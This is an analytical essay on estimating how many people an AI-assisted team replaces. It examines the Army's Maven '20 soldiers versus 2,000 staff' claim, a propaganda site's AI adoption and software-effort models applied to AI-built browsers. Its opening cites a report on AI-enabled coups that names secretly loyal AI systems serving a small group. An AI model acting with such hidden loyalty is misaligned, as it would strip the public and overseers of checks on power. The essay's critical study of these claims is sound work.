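# Building large-organization baselines for comparison with AI-assisted teams

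## Why the large human organization is missing from the experiment

A large-organization baseline is an estimate of what hundreds or thousands of coordinated people would achieve on a task without artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers need one to judge how far AI lets a small team do the work of an institution. A drug trial usually compares the treated patients with a second group of patients. Researchers seldom run an equivalent group when the comparison is with a ministry, a military headquarters or a large engineering firm, so they compare the small team with a substitute.

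The interest in the number is partly political. If AI lets 20 people do what took 2,000 (a ratio that comes from a military comparison with 2003), whoever directs the 20 no longer has to win the cooperation of the other 1,980. The fullest statement of this worry is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. The report argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and that this dependence spreads power through society. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one leader would end the dependence, and strikes and civil disobedience would become much less effective. The report is about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, well beyond what existed in April 2025, and it lists secretly loyal AI and exclusive access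 to powerful AI as further dangers. A headcount comparison can test one part of this argument by showing how many people a leader could do without on a particular task. It can't show whether the remaining 20 would go along, or whether that task matters much for holding power.

### Uplift, baselines and controls

Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than they, or a stated comparison group, achieve without it. Because the word suggests a benefit, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that measure AI's effect on people, avoids it as a main label. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study based on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, keep the word but call it a misnomer, since some trials find no improvement. Uplift written as a ratio can therefore equal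 1 or fall below it.

A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of people without AI. It stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened on the same task in the condition that nobody ran. Medicine has the most settled vocabulary for choosing this stand-in. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guidance document, separates two kinds of control that matter for organizations. A concurrent control is a group from the same population that goes through the same trial over the same period. A historical control is a group that was studied earlier. The guidance accepts historical controls in the unusual cases where an illness is predictable enough that doctors already know how untreated patients fare. The performance of a headquarters planning an unfamiliar campaign is unlikely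 to be that predictable.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between "control" and "baseline", which are often used interchangeably. They use "control" for a study's own comparison group, which identifies the effect of AI within that study, and "baseline" for the reference point that makes the size of that effect meaningful. A trial can have an excellent control and still lack the baseline its readers want. For example, comparing fifty analysts who have AI with fifty who don't would show how AI affects an analyst's work, but not how large an intelligence agency the fifty with AI could replace.

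### Output, headcount and time

Claims about small teams mix up three quantities. Output per person is what a team produces in a fixed time, divided by its size. Headcount at equal output is the number of people needed to produce the same thing in the same time without AI; dividing it by the size of the AI-assisted team gives the headcount ratio. Time at equal output is how long the AI-assisted team and the group without AI each take to reach the same result.

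Suppose 20 analysts with AI produce ten times as many usable assessments in a week as 20 analysts without it. The number of unassisted analysts needed to match them depends on how output grows with team size, which is commonly written as output = k × (team size)^b, where k is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Output per person falls as the team grows if b is below 1, for instance because people spend more of the week in meetings, and rises if b is above 1. The matching team would have 20 × 10^(1/b) members.

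| Scaling exponent b | Unassisted analysts needed to match | Headcount ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 136 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 356 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 100 |

A single experimental result is therefore compatible with headcount ratios from 7 to 100. A team of 20 that "replaces 2,000" may be only ten times as productive as 20 ordinary people, rather than a hundred times, if the large organization wastes most of its members' effort.

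A team with ten times the weekly output does not finish a single job ten times sooner, because some steps have to wait for an approval, a delivery or an answer from another agency. A staff of 2,000 might have taken the same two weeks as the AI-assisted team of 20, which would make the headcount ratio 100 and the time ratio 1. Forethought's concern is about headcount, while an employer's wage bill depends on output per person and a commander racing an opponent cares mostly about time.

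### What a wrong baseline does to the estimate

True uplift is the AI-assisted team's output divided by the true baseline output. Estimated uplift is the same output divided by whatever baseline the researcher assumed. The team's output cancels when one compares the two, which leaves

estimated uplift = true uplift × (true baseline output ÷ assumed baseline output).

A baseline set 30% too low multiplies the uplift estimate by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A true doubling is then estimated as 2.86. An AI system that makes no difference appears to add 43%, and one that slows its users down, with a true uplift of 0.8, appears to help them, with an estimated uplift of 1.14. A baseline set 30% too high distorts the estimate less, multiplying it by 0.77. The gap is wider for 50% errors, since a baseline 50% too low doubles the estimate and one 50% too high cuts it by only a third.

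Adding another 500 AI-assisted teams would make the numerator more precise but would not correct the error in the ratio. The FDA guidance calls this kind of error "bias", a systematic tendency for an estimate to deviate from the true value. Larger samples reduce chance error, but they don't remove bias.

Measurement errors can distort headcount ratios more than output ratios. If a researcher underestimates a small unassisted team's output by 30% and then scales it up with the power law above, the headcount ratio is off by a factor of 1.43^(1/b). That factor is 1.43 when b is 1, 1.56 when b is 0.8 and 2.04 when b is 0.5.

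### The price of a real comparison

Hiring a large organization to do the task would cost roughly $11 million to $19 million in wages and benefits, assuming a thousand people work six 40-hour weeks, or 240,000 hours in total. The higher estimate uses the March 2026 cost of management and professional staff in US private industry, which was $78.10 an hour according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). That comes to about $18.7 million. The lower estimate, about $11.3 million, uses the June average for all private-industry workers, $46.89 an hour, from the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Neither estimate includes offices, computers, recruitment, or the people who design the task and grade the results.

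Some governments and companies could pay $18.7 million, but it would buy only one observation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomizing at the level at which participants influence one another. Members of an organization influence one another constantly, so a thousand colleagues in one hierarchy count statistically as a single unit.

The same guidelines suggest a significance threshold of 0.005 or stricter and, where a field has no better benchmark, planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at that threshold, the standard sample-size formula gives about 167 units per group. If the units are organizations, the human side alone would cost about $3.1 billion. However, anyone who believes the 20-against-2,000 claim expects a far larger effect. For an effect of two standard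 deviations, the formula gives only seven organizations per group, which would cost about $131 million, though it somewhat underestimates the number needed when samples are this small.

Actual trials are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Even individual professionals can be too expensive, which is why one interviewee studied AI in legal work with law students instead of practicing lawyers. The expense also recurs. Another interviewee pointed out that researchers can't rerun a human trial on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit participants again each time.

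### What money cannot quickly buy

A thousand new hires would need time to become a working organization. Members of an established headquarters know which form goes to whom, whose objections can stop a plan, and which neighboring offices respond to requests. They have also made mistakes together and changed their habits as a result. New hires would spend a good part of their six weeks settling who decides what. Many military and intelligence tasks also require security clearances. Higher pay wouldn't shorten the wait for these, and the people who already hold them have jobs elsewhere.

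For these reasons, an improvised organization would probably do worse than the established one it represents. That would set the baseline too low and, by the identity above, make AI look better than it is, even in an experiment that cost $18.7 million.

Using an existing organization avoids that problem but creates others. Its leaders would have to suspend ordinary work for weeks, and those who agree may be the ones with spare time or a stake in the result. This would introduce selection bias, a distortion that arises when the people studied differ systematically from those of interest. The organization would also have to work without AI, and participants who do so are becoming hard to find even for small trials. Paskov and colleagues report that their interviewees found "no AI" difficult to define, because everyday software now includes AI tools, and difficult to enforce, because members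 of a control group can open a chatbot. In a large staff, one violation can affect many people's work, as when fifty colleagues who followed the rules rely on one officer's AI-written summary.

### What existing standards ask for

Human baselines have quality problems even when no organization is involved. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) applies a checklist, drawn from measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation, to 115 human baselines. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between human and AI performance robustly, although developers often call models "super-human" based on such comparisons. The paper deals with comparisons between people and models, where a short test may be enough. The same faults are harder to detect when the baseline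 is an organization working for weeks.

The 2026 trial guidelines, which cover people who use AI, are strict about the comparison group. Conditions should be identical except for access to AI. Researchers should specify and justify what the control group gets instead, whether that is no tool, an alternative tool, standard practice or a placebo interface with the AI features switched off. They should log which tools participants actually use, score both groups with the same rubric, and collect data on skill and AI experience before assigning groups.

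The 33 guidelines are for randomizing human participants. They mention teams only as clusters to randomize together or as channels through which AI use spreads from one group to the other, and none covers a control group the size of an organization. They also exclude observational and quasi-experimental designs, though they note that quasi-experiments may be more feasible in some organizational settings. Most substitutes for a large organization rely on these excluded designs.

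A comparison of 20 people with AI and 2,000 without it has to break the central rule that the two sides should differ in only one factor. They differ in both AI access and headcount because the aim is to find the headcount at which their outputs match. Testing a single human organization isn't enough to find that number. If the 2,000 people do slightly better than the 20, the true match might be 1,900 or 300, and an experimenter would have to run organizations of several sizes to find out, at several times the cost.

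If a team of 20 people using AI and an organization of 2,000 score equally, AI may have done the work of 1,980 people, or the graders may have been unable to tell an excellent plan from an adequate one. The FDA guidance describes the same problem in drug trials, warning that a finding of "no worse than the standard treatment" supports a drug only if the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from a weak one.

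*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for understanding uplift in groups as well, because some threats come from groups and institutions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, at least makes a missing baseline visible. Under the standard, developers who ran a human comparison should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers who ran none should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as earlier model scores or expert judgment.

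Researchers who want to compare a small AI-assisted team with a large organization have used four reference points. Historical records show how many people an institution once assigned to a similar job and what they produced. Organizational statistics, such as typical output per employee or per year of work, let a researcher estimate how much human labor the AI-assisted team's product would normally require. In exercises and wargames, experienced human planners work on an artificial problem under rules that an AI-assisted team can also follow. Researchers can also have small human teams work without AI alongside the assisted ones, then scale their results up to the size of the organization.

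## Historical records: 20 soldiers compared with a staff of 2,000 in 2003

The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 comes from a single paragraph in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief about software procurement written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters kept ready for sudden deployments, helped develop a targeting system called Maven and used it in a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco, the corps showed that it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which directed strikes on targets that might soon move or disappear. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

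The 2003 staff is a historical control for the corps. If the two performed equally well and both headcounts cover the same work, the corps needed about one-hundredth as many people.

### The system and the evidence for a match

The Maven Smart System gathers data from satellites, drones and other sensors and shows them on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, mark possible targets. An analyst checks the marks, the chain of command approves or rejects a strike, and the software sends the request to a firing unit and stores the damage assessment. The software also compares available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same job used to take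 eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

CSET's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. It also attended one development exercise, in June 2023, and used press reports and contract records. The corps was a formal partner in the research and shared data from the system. These sources are good evidence on how a program got through the Pentagon's bureaucracy, which was the brief's subject. They are weaker evidence on whether the program equaled a staff that had dispersed twenty years earlier, since most interviewees had built, used or overseen the system.

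Probasco published no performance measure for the match, such as targets per hour, time from detection to strike, or error rate. None of the brief's 29 endnotes supports the comparison or the statement that the 2003 cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history. The Army may have a measure, since General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco says that details of how the corps applies the system are not appropriate to publish, which would explain the gap, but outsiders still can't check the claim.

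The claim has also become stronger in retelling. Probasco wrote of an "ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell, which could mean handling a single target as quickly. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described 20 soldiers managing "the same workload", which would mean handling as many targets. Army leaders set the headline's figure of 1,000 targets an hour as a goal, and Probasco does not report that anyone has reached it. By 2026 CSIS was quoting the CSET paragraph as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains.

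### Who the 2,000 were

The 2,000 were probably the staff of the whole air headquarters. The air commander's staff counted 1,966 people in the Combined Air Operations Center on March 21, up from 672 before the war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary from the last days of the invasion. Probasco gives no source for "more than two thousand," but this is the closest official figure. It is not broken down by job.

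The center, at an air base in Saudi Arabia, ran the entire air war. According to a wartime U.S. Air Force news report, its staff picked targets, chose aircraft and munitions, planned around Iraqi air defenses and coordinated the routes of hundreds of aircraft at a time. An earlier U.S. Air Force caption, *Planes over water*, lists time-sensitive targeting as one duty alongside missile defense, search and rescue, and support for special forces.

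The summary covers 30 days (720 hours), in which the coalition flew 41,404 sorties. The staff also managed about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day and oversaw 55 rescue missions and 158 leaflet missions. By comparison, the summary lists 156 missions against "time-sensitive targets", a category limited to Iraqi leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction. In another 686 missions, aircraft already in the air were sent after mobile or otherwise important targets. The two groups total 842 missions, or about 28 a day.

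A much smaller team handled these targets. Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account written during the war, describes the center's time-sensitive targeting cell as a "25-person team". This is almost certainly the cell that Probasco calls time-critical. StrategyPage (2003) reported that the team was on duty around the clock, and Orban does not say whether the number covers one shift or all of them. If it covers one shift, the whole team would have had 50 people working two twelve-hour shifts, or 75 working three eight-hour shifts.

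The 25 could not have worked alone, because they cleared every attack with other planners in the center and relied on intelligence and aircraft that other people managed. Probasco's phrase "benefitted from" is fair in that sense. But the brief's conclusion omits this qualification and credits the corps with comparable efficiency using "two thousand fewer staff".

Some of the people who assigned targets worked outside the air operations center. Ritchie, an official historian of Britain's Royal Air Force, explains in the article *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation Telic* that during attacks on Iraqi ground forces, Army, Marine and special operations control centers matched aircraft to targets. Aircrews took over other decisions that the air operations center normally made, such as which weapon to use. These attacks accounted for 15,592 of the roughly 19,900 aim points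 (the individual spots at which weapons are directed) that the Air Force recorded as struck. The center's staff of 1,966 therefore includes many people who had nothing to do with fleeting targets and leaves out others who assigned them every day.

### Who stood behind the 20

Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part in developing the system, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor recruited and managed the others, and another tested the software continuously. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the system and collected complaints. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, the developers improved it at the soldiers' request.

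The exercises also depended on people elsewhere. One, Scarlet Dragon Oasis, took place in several states, including North Carolina, Georgia, Utah and Florida, and used equipment from all the services, according to a military news report on DVIDS. It is reasonable to leave out pilots and gun crews, as the 2003 headcount does, but harder to justify leaving out everyone who supplied the cell with data, because the 2003 headcount includes the intelligence staff of an entire headquarters.

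Software developers are harder to count. The 2003 cell had its own coordination software, which the military had tested in experiments in 2002, and nobody has added its programmers to the 1,966. But thousands of people can use a finished program. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, so it would be unfair to count all of its developers toward one cell of 20. An engineer who has to be present for the cell to function, however, belongs in the headcount as much as a soldier does. Counting these engineers matters to the political worry about small groups replacing institutions, because a leader who needs them still needs their cooperation.

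### The ratio under different boundaries

CSET gives no headcount for the companies, so the last two rows of this table use a purely illustrative assumption that each company kept five people at work supporting the cell.

| Boundary | 2003 | 18th Airborne Corps | Headcount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole air center against one cell | 1,966 | 20 | 98 |
| Cell against cell, one shift each | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
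| Cell against cell, if the 2003 cell had two shifts and the corps's 20 covered a full day | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Whole air center against cell and 21 companies | 1,966 | 125 | 16 |
| Whole air center against cell and 70 companies | 1,966 | 370 | 5 |

The first row, the published claim, is the hardest to defend because it compares a complete headquarters with a single team. Comparing cell with cell uses the same kind of unit but probably understates the change, since Maven may do work that imagery analysts elsewhere in the center once did for the cell's 25 people. If a tenth of the rest of the center had in effect been working for the cell, the 2003 figure would be 219 and the ratio about 11. No published account gives the actual share. Any ratio from slightly above 1 to the mid-teens seems compatible with the public record, and every ratio in that range depends on the unpublished finding that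 the two groups performed equally well.

Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led the Army's work, has since claimed a smaller reduction. After retiring as a colonel, he said on a podcast that Maven had made it possible to plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War with a tenth as many people, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary of a 2026 investigation by The Economist. He added that the system has improved since. If he was referring to the air operations center, a tenth of its staff would be about 197 people. The two claims do not necessarily conflict, because planning a whole operation is a larger job than running one cell. O'Callaghan's claim is the better comparison because it compares one whole staff with another, but he is the system's chief advocate and no published data support the claim.

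Accounts of Maven also use "tenfold" for two other quantities. CSIS reports a tenfold increase in the number of targets that US forces can strike in a day, and it quotes an anonymous official who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed. Neither figure implies that a tenth of the people could do the work, because a staff of the same size could make each decision ten times faster and so make more decisions.

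### Twenty years of other technology

Even with exact headcounts, the comparison would not separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed between 2003 and 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force summary, the coalition's total communications bandwidth rose from 113 megabits before the invasion to 783 megabits during it. A single fast home connection now carries more. The coalition collected 3,200 hours of drone and other aerial video in 720 hours, the equivalent of four to five cameras running continuously. By 2024, one US command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources.

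Much of what Maven does with those sources is ordinary data engineering. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in 2026 that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. This was an offhand estimate, but if it were literally true and conventional software had eliminated all of the gathering, a staff could have shrunk by a factor of 33 without any AI. An unassisted team with 2023 networks, shared maps and digital approval forms would surely need fewer people than the 2003 staff did, so the historical baseline overstates the uplift from AI, though the public record doesn't show by how much.

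A concurrent control could separate the two effects. The corps could run the same exercise with two similar teams, giving both the full Maven interface but switching off the computer-vision models for one. This looks feasible because, as Probasco reports, operators already disable algorithms when they notice that accuracy has fallen. The Air Force has since done something similar, giving human planners and AI tools the same problems.

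### Exercise against war, speed against correctness

Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and grew into an event held three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. The exercises progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Army Times' *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* describes one in which participants scanned 7,200 square kilometers between Virginia and Georgia and dropped two bombs on a range. This may not be the exercise behind CSET's claim. The 2003 cell watched an area where Iraqi forces were returning fire and which Orban puts at about 500 by 700 miles, more than a hundred times as large as the area scanned in the exercise.

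The wartime targets were also small, mobile and often dispersed, concealed or in towns, according to Ritchie. Practice targets on a range don't move into residential streets, and misidentifying one kills nobody. These differences probably make the exercise easier and the estimated uplift too high. Neither side had as clear an advantage in rehearsal. The corps practiced repeatedly with its system, but the 2003 staff had also prepared for months, building dossiers of threats and targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*.

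The choice of the 2003 cell has the opposite effect. If it really was the most efficient in US history, matching it would mean more than matching an average cell. However, the wartime praise needs some discounting. Orban, an Air Force public affairs sergeant, quotes officers who provided support to ground troops within two or three minutes and aimed to send crews home with no bombs left. Ritchie, writing later from official records, found that significant numbers of aircraft returned with their weapons because controllers had no target for them or because the crews could not attack the one they had. Intelligence analysts could not keep up, and damage assessments rarely arrived in time to affect planning. Most of these failures seem to have arisen outside the 25-person cell, in the control of air support for ground forces, but they still count against the wider staff of 2,000 in CSET's comparison.

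None of these accounts shows how often the 2003 cell was right. Its members estimated the risk to civilians before each strike and chose weapons to reduce it, according to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003). That takes time, so a team that skipped it would look more efficient on any measure of speed. The Air Force summary lists thousands of bombs by type, but *Air force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (Government Executive, 2003) points out that it did not assess their accuracy. Nobody can therefore recover a full quality score for the baseline from that summary, even if the Army published such a score for the exercises.

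### Target counts in the 2026 Iran war

Unlike the exercises, the war that began on February 28, 2026 had real stakes. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. The total reached 6,000 after two weeks, according to the podcast ChinaTalk, whose guests compared the tally to Vietnam War body counts.

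A tenfold increase implies that the earlier limit was about 100 targets a day. Yet the 2003 summary records an average of 663 aim points struck per day for a month, while 6,000 targets in two weeks is about 430 a day. The higher 2003 figure does not mean that the 2003 staff was faster, because one target, such as an airfield, can contain many aim points, and much of the 2003 total came from attacks on troops in the field. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the unit of counting, and CSIS does not say which earlier figure it used.

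The counts also don't show whether a target was the right one. On the first morning, US forces struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. In *Kill Chain*, an essay on the strike, Baker (2026) reports that 175 to 180 people died, most of them girls between seven and twelve. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek (November 2026), in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI". Palantir, which built much of Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India (September 2026) reported in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery".

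A count of targets struck goes up by one whether the building is a missile store or a school. If one staff approved 1,000 strikes in a day and a slower staff rejected 100 of them after a second look, the faster staff would have the higher count, but the count would omit the most important difference between them, which is how well they checked the targets. To claim that two staffs perform equally well at targeting, a study needs to compare at least their rates of wrongful strikes and missed targets as well as their speed, using the same definitions for both periods.

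### What records offer that experiments cannot

Despite these faults, the 2003 records cost almost nothing to use and document conditions that no experimenter could reproduce. Nearly 2,000 people worked together for weeks, under pressure from an enemy and a commander's deadlines, on a problem where mistakes killed people. None of them had access to a chatbot, a restriction that today's trials struggle to enforce.

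The 2003 staff was less settled than its reputation suggests. It had almost tripled in size for the war, and only about 43 percent of its members had formal training in running an air operations center. It probably had some of the awkwardness of an improvised organization. The figure of 1,966 may therefore be a reasonable count of the people a military needs in a crisis, but a poor estimate of how many a practiced staff would need.

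Researchers could make a stronger comparison from records by using individual cases instead of headcounts and reputations. If the military kept time-stamped logs of the 842 missions, researchers could give an AI-assisted team the information that was available in 2003, restrict it to the same sensors, and ask graders to score both teams' decisions without knowing which team made each one. Only the 2003 staff would have faced a live enemy, but the task, data and scoring would match, and two decades of advances in networking would no longer separate the teams.

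### One organization before and after AI

Another way to narrow the gap is to use the same organization for both sides of the comparison. Morgan Wack and colleagues did this in *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025) with DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that presented itself as an American news outlet. Its operators began using generative AI to produce articles in September 2023. The researchers compared the site's output before and after the change and ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from both periods. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and the newer articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

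The design avoids several of the problems in the Maven comparison. The outlet had the same purpose and published the same kind of product in both periods, so the comparison is not between a headquarters and a team. The periods are consecutive, so other technology had little time to change. The survey also addresses quality, at least as a propagandist would define it, by testing whether the additional articles still persuaded readers. CSET's brief has no published equivalent of this survey.

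The comparison may also be biased because the outlet's operators chose when to adopt AI, and they may have done so because they were about to expand anyway, with more money or staff. The Hamas attack on Israel and the war in Gaza also began in October 2023, within weeks of the switch, and would have given any political website more to write about. Comparing the outlet with similar ones that did not adopt AI at the time could show how much of the growth was due to the news, though it would be difficult to find propaganda sites that match in other respects. Medical researchers have measured this kind of error by checking historical comparison groups against randomized ones.

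The study also measures output without counting the people who produced it. If a site with five employees doubles its articles, output per person doubles if the staff stays the same but doesn't change if the site hires five more people that month. An outside observer couldn't tell these cases apart. Even a confirmed doubling of output per person would only compare a small operation with its own past. Estimating the size of newsroom the outlet now matches would also require an estimate of how many articles a newsroom produces per employee.

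## Organizational statistics: pricing AI-written software in human years

Software companies have the most developed figures on output per employee. Researchers can use these figures to estimate how much human labor a finished program would normally take, without finding a similar past project. The estimate requires a measure of the program's size and the rate at which people produce software. When AI wrote the program, the size measure causes most of the problems.

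### Function points and the ISBSG repository

The simplest measure of a program's size is lines of code, but one programmer can write a feature in 100 lines and another can write the same feature in 1,000. Function points avoid this by counting what a program does for its user. A trained counter lists the program's inputs, outputs, inquiries (simple lookups), internal files and interfaces to other systems, then gives each a weight. In the version maintained by the International Function Point Users Group, items of average complexity score 4, 5, 4, 10 and 7 respectively. A small ordering system with three inputs, two outputs, two inquiries, two files and one interface, all of average complexity, would have 57 function points.

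The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a nonprofit founded in 1997, collects records of how long such systems take. It usually measures productivity in hours per function point, and it measures speed in function points per calendar month, according to its *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (2026). Its repository held 13,147 projects in September 2025.

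*An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity* (Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi, 2018) analyzed an earlier release of about 6,000 projects. It excluded more than half of them because they had poor data, missing fields or incompatible size measures, or were very small or very large. This left 989 new developments and 1,570 enhancements of existing software.

The median new development produced 0.110 function points per hour. At that rate, the 57-point ordering system would take one person about 520 hours, or a little over three months. The slowest project produced 0.006 points per hour and the fastest 3.96, a 660-fold difference. The same system would take 9,500 hours at the slowest rate and 14 at the fastest. Some of the spread reflects the programming language. Median productivity was 0.044 points per hour for projects in C# and 0.425 for those in Microsoft Access,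 perhaps because companies use Access for simpler jobs. A researcher who chose the wrong language group could therefore misjudge the human baseline by a factor of almost ten.

Lavazza and colleagues also tested whether large projects need more effort per function point than small ones by fitting a power law of effort against size. They found no uniform effect, since some of the factors they examined were associated with economies of scale and others with diseconomies. The repository therefore offers no dependable exponent for extrapolating from its typical project, which is small, to a large organization's output.

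The ISBSG repository contains few large teams, so it provides little data for checking an extrapolation to large teams. ISBSG's *Development & Enhancement Repository Demographics* (2025) gives team size for 4,882 projects. More than two-thirds had fewer than ten people, and only 54 had more than 100. Nearly 94% of the projects whose application group is known were business applications, so the repository is a much better guide to billing systems than to web browsers or weapons software.

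### ISBSG's comparison of projects before and after AI

In February 2026 ISBSG used its own records to estimate the effect of AI coding assistants. *Impact of AI on Productivity and Delivery Speed* compares projects from before and after the adoption of tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. ISBSG's public summary does not give the number of projects or the size of the effect.

This comparison has a common unit of output, unlike the one between the 18th Airborne Corps and the 2003 air center. But the later group is probably small. The repository had grown to 13,718 projects by August 2026, an increase of only 571 in about a year, and some of those may be older projects that companies submitted late. The two groups may also differ in more than AI. If more of the recent projects used a high-productivity language, or came from companies that were already efficient, the difference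 would look like an effect of AI. Matching projects by language, size and company would reduce this problem but would shrink the sample further.

*Measuring AI Impact on Software Engineering Productivity and Quality* (2025) proposes measuring AI's effect within one organization by combining statistical sampling with COSMIC function points, a newer variant of function points that counts movements of data. The paper presents this method as a way to test claims of tenfold productivity gains, which are otherwise hard to verify.

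### The COCOMO II formula

Counting function points takes a trained person and a clear specification, whereas a computer can count lines of code in seconds. This makes COCOMO II, the Constructive Cost Model published by Barry Boehm and colleagues in 2000, a tempting tool for pricing AI-written programs. The formula is

person-months = A × (thousands of lines)^E × effort multipliers.

The constant A is 2.94. The exponent E is 0.91 plus one-hundredth of the sum of five scores for factors such as how mature the organization's process is and how well the team works together. With nominal (average) scores, the sum is 18.97, so E is about 1.10. The 17 effort multipliers adjust for factors such as the product's complexity and the programmers' skill, and all equal 1 in the nominal case.

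Since E is above 1, doubling the number of lines multiplies the effort by 2.14. Equivalently, output grows as effort to the power 0.91, which is the scaling exponent b if people and months are interchangeable. A team of 20 that wrote ten times as much code as 20 unassisted programmers would then match the output of about 252 unassisted programmers, a headcount ratio of 12.6.

People and months are not fully interchangeable, so the model has a second formula for how long a project should take. For a million lines of code, the nominal values give about 5,850 person-months, spread over 58 months with an average staff of 101. Fitting the same labor into one week would require more than 25,000 people, and no organization could coordinate them. An estimate in person-years is therefore an estimate of total labor, which researchers can convert to a headcount only if they also fix a realistic schedule.

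The ratings leave an analyst plenty of discretion. Moving all five scores from best to worst raises the estimate for a million lines of code from about 1,600 person-months to about 14,000. The multiplier for complexity alone ranges from 0.73 to 1.74.

### Two browsers

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described an experiment in which AI agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's own account, reports that hundreds of agents ran at the same time for close to a week. Some planned and created tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin does not report how many people supervised them or for how many hours.

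A programmer who posts as embedding-shape was annoyed by the publicity and tried to build a browser with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* lists the rules: three days in total, no outside code libraries except those that come with the operating system, and a program that runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and can display some websites. The result had about 20,000 lines of code, with about 14,000 for the browser engine and Linux support and 6,000 for Windows and macOS support.

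Lin puts Cursor's browser at over 1 million lines, while *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) puts it at about 1.6 million. A figure of about 3 million also circulated. With nominal values throughout, COCOMO II estimates the effort to write the two programs as follows.

| Program | Lines | Person-months | Person-years | Average staff over the model's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
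| embedding-shape's browser | 20,000 | 79 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor's browser, Lin's count | 1 million | 5,850 | 490 | 101 |
| Cursor's browser, Willison's count | 1.6 million | 9,800 | 820 | 144 |
| Cursor's browser, highest count | 3 million | 19,600 | 1,630 | 231 |

The choice of line count alone changes the baseline for Cursor's browser by a factor of more than three. Part of the difference may come from what each person counted and when. COCOMO II is meant to use a count of logical statements, which excludes blank lines and comments, so a raw count of everything in a repository is larger.

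Depending on the count, the formula values Cursor's browser at 74 to 247 times as much human labor as the smaller browser. The programs did not differ nearly that much. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post with the same title as Lin's, Willison (2026) describes building and running Cursor's browser on a Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, though its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, with some misplaced quotation marks. He found this very impressive but did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox soon. He was also impressed by the smaller browser, which displayed pages written in HTML and CSS, the standard languages for a page's content and appearance.

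Cursor's project was probably more ambitious. Its build instructions include a separate component for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, and the smaller browser saved work by leaving text and images to the operating system. Nobody has published a function-point count for either. If Cursor's browser did five times as much and had been written as compactly as the smaller one, it would have had 100,000 lines, for which the formula gives 465 person-months. The estimate of 5,850 would still be nearly 13 times too high.

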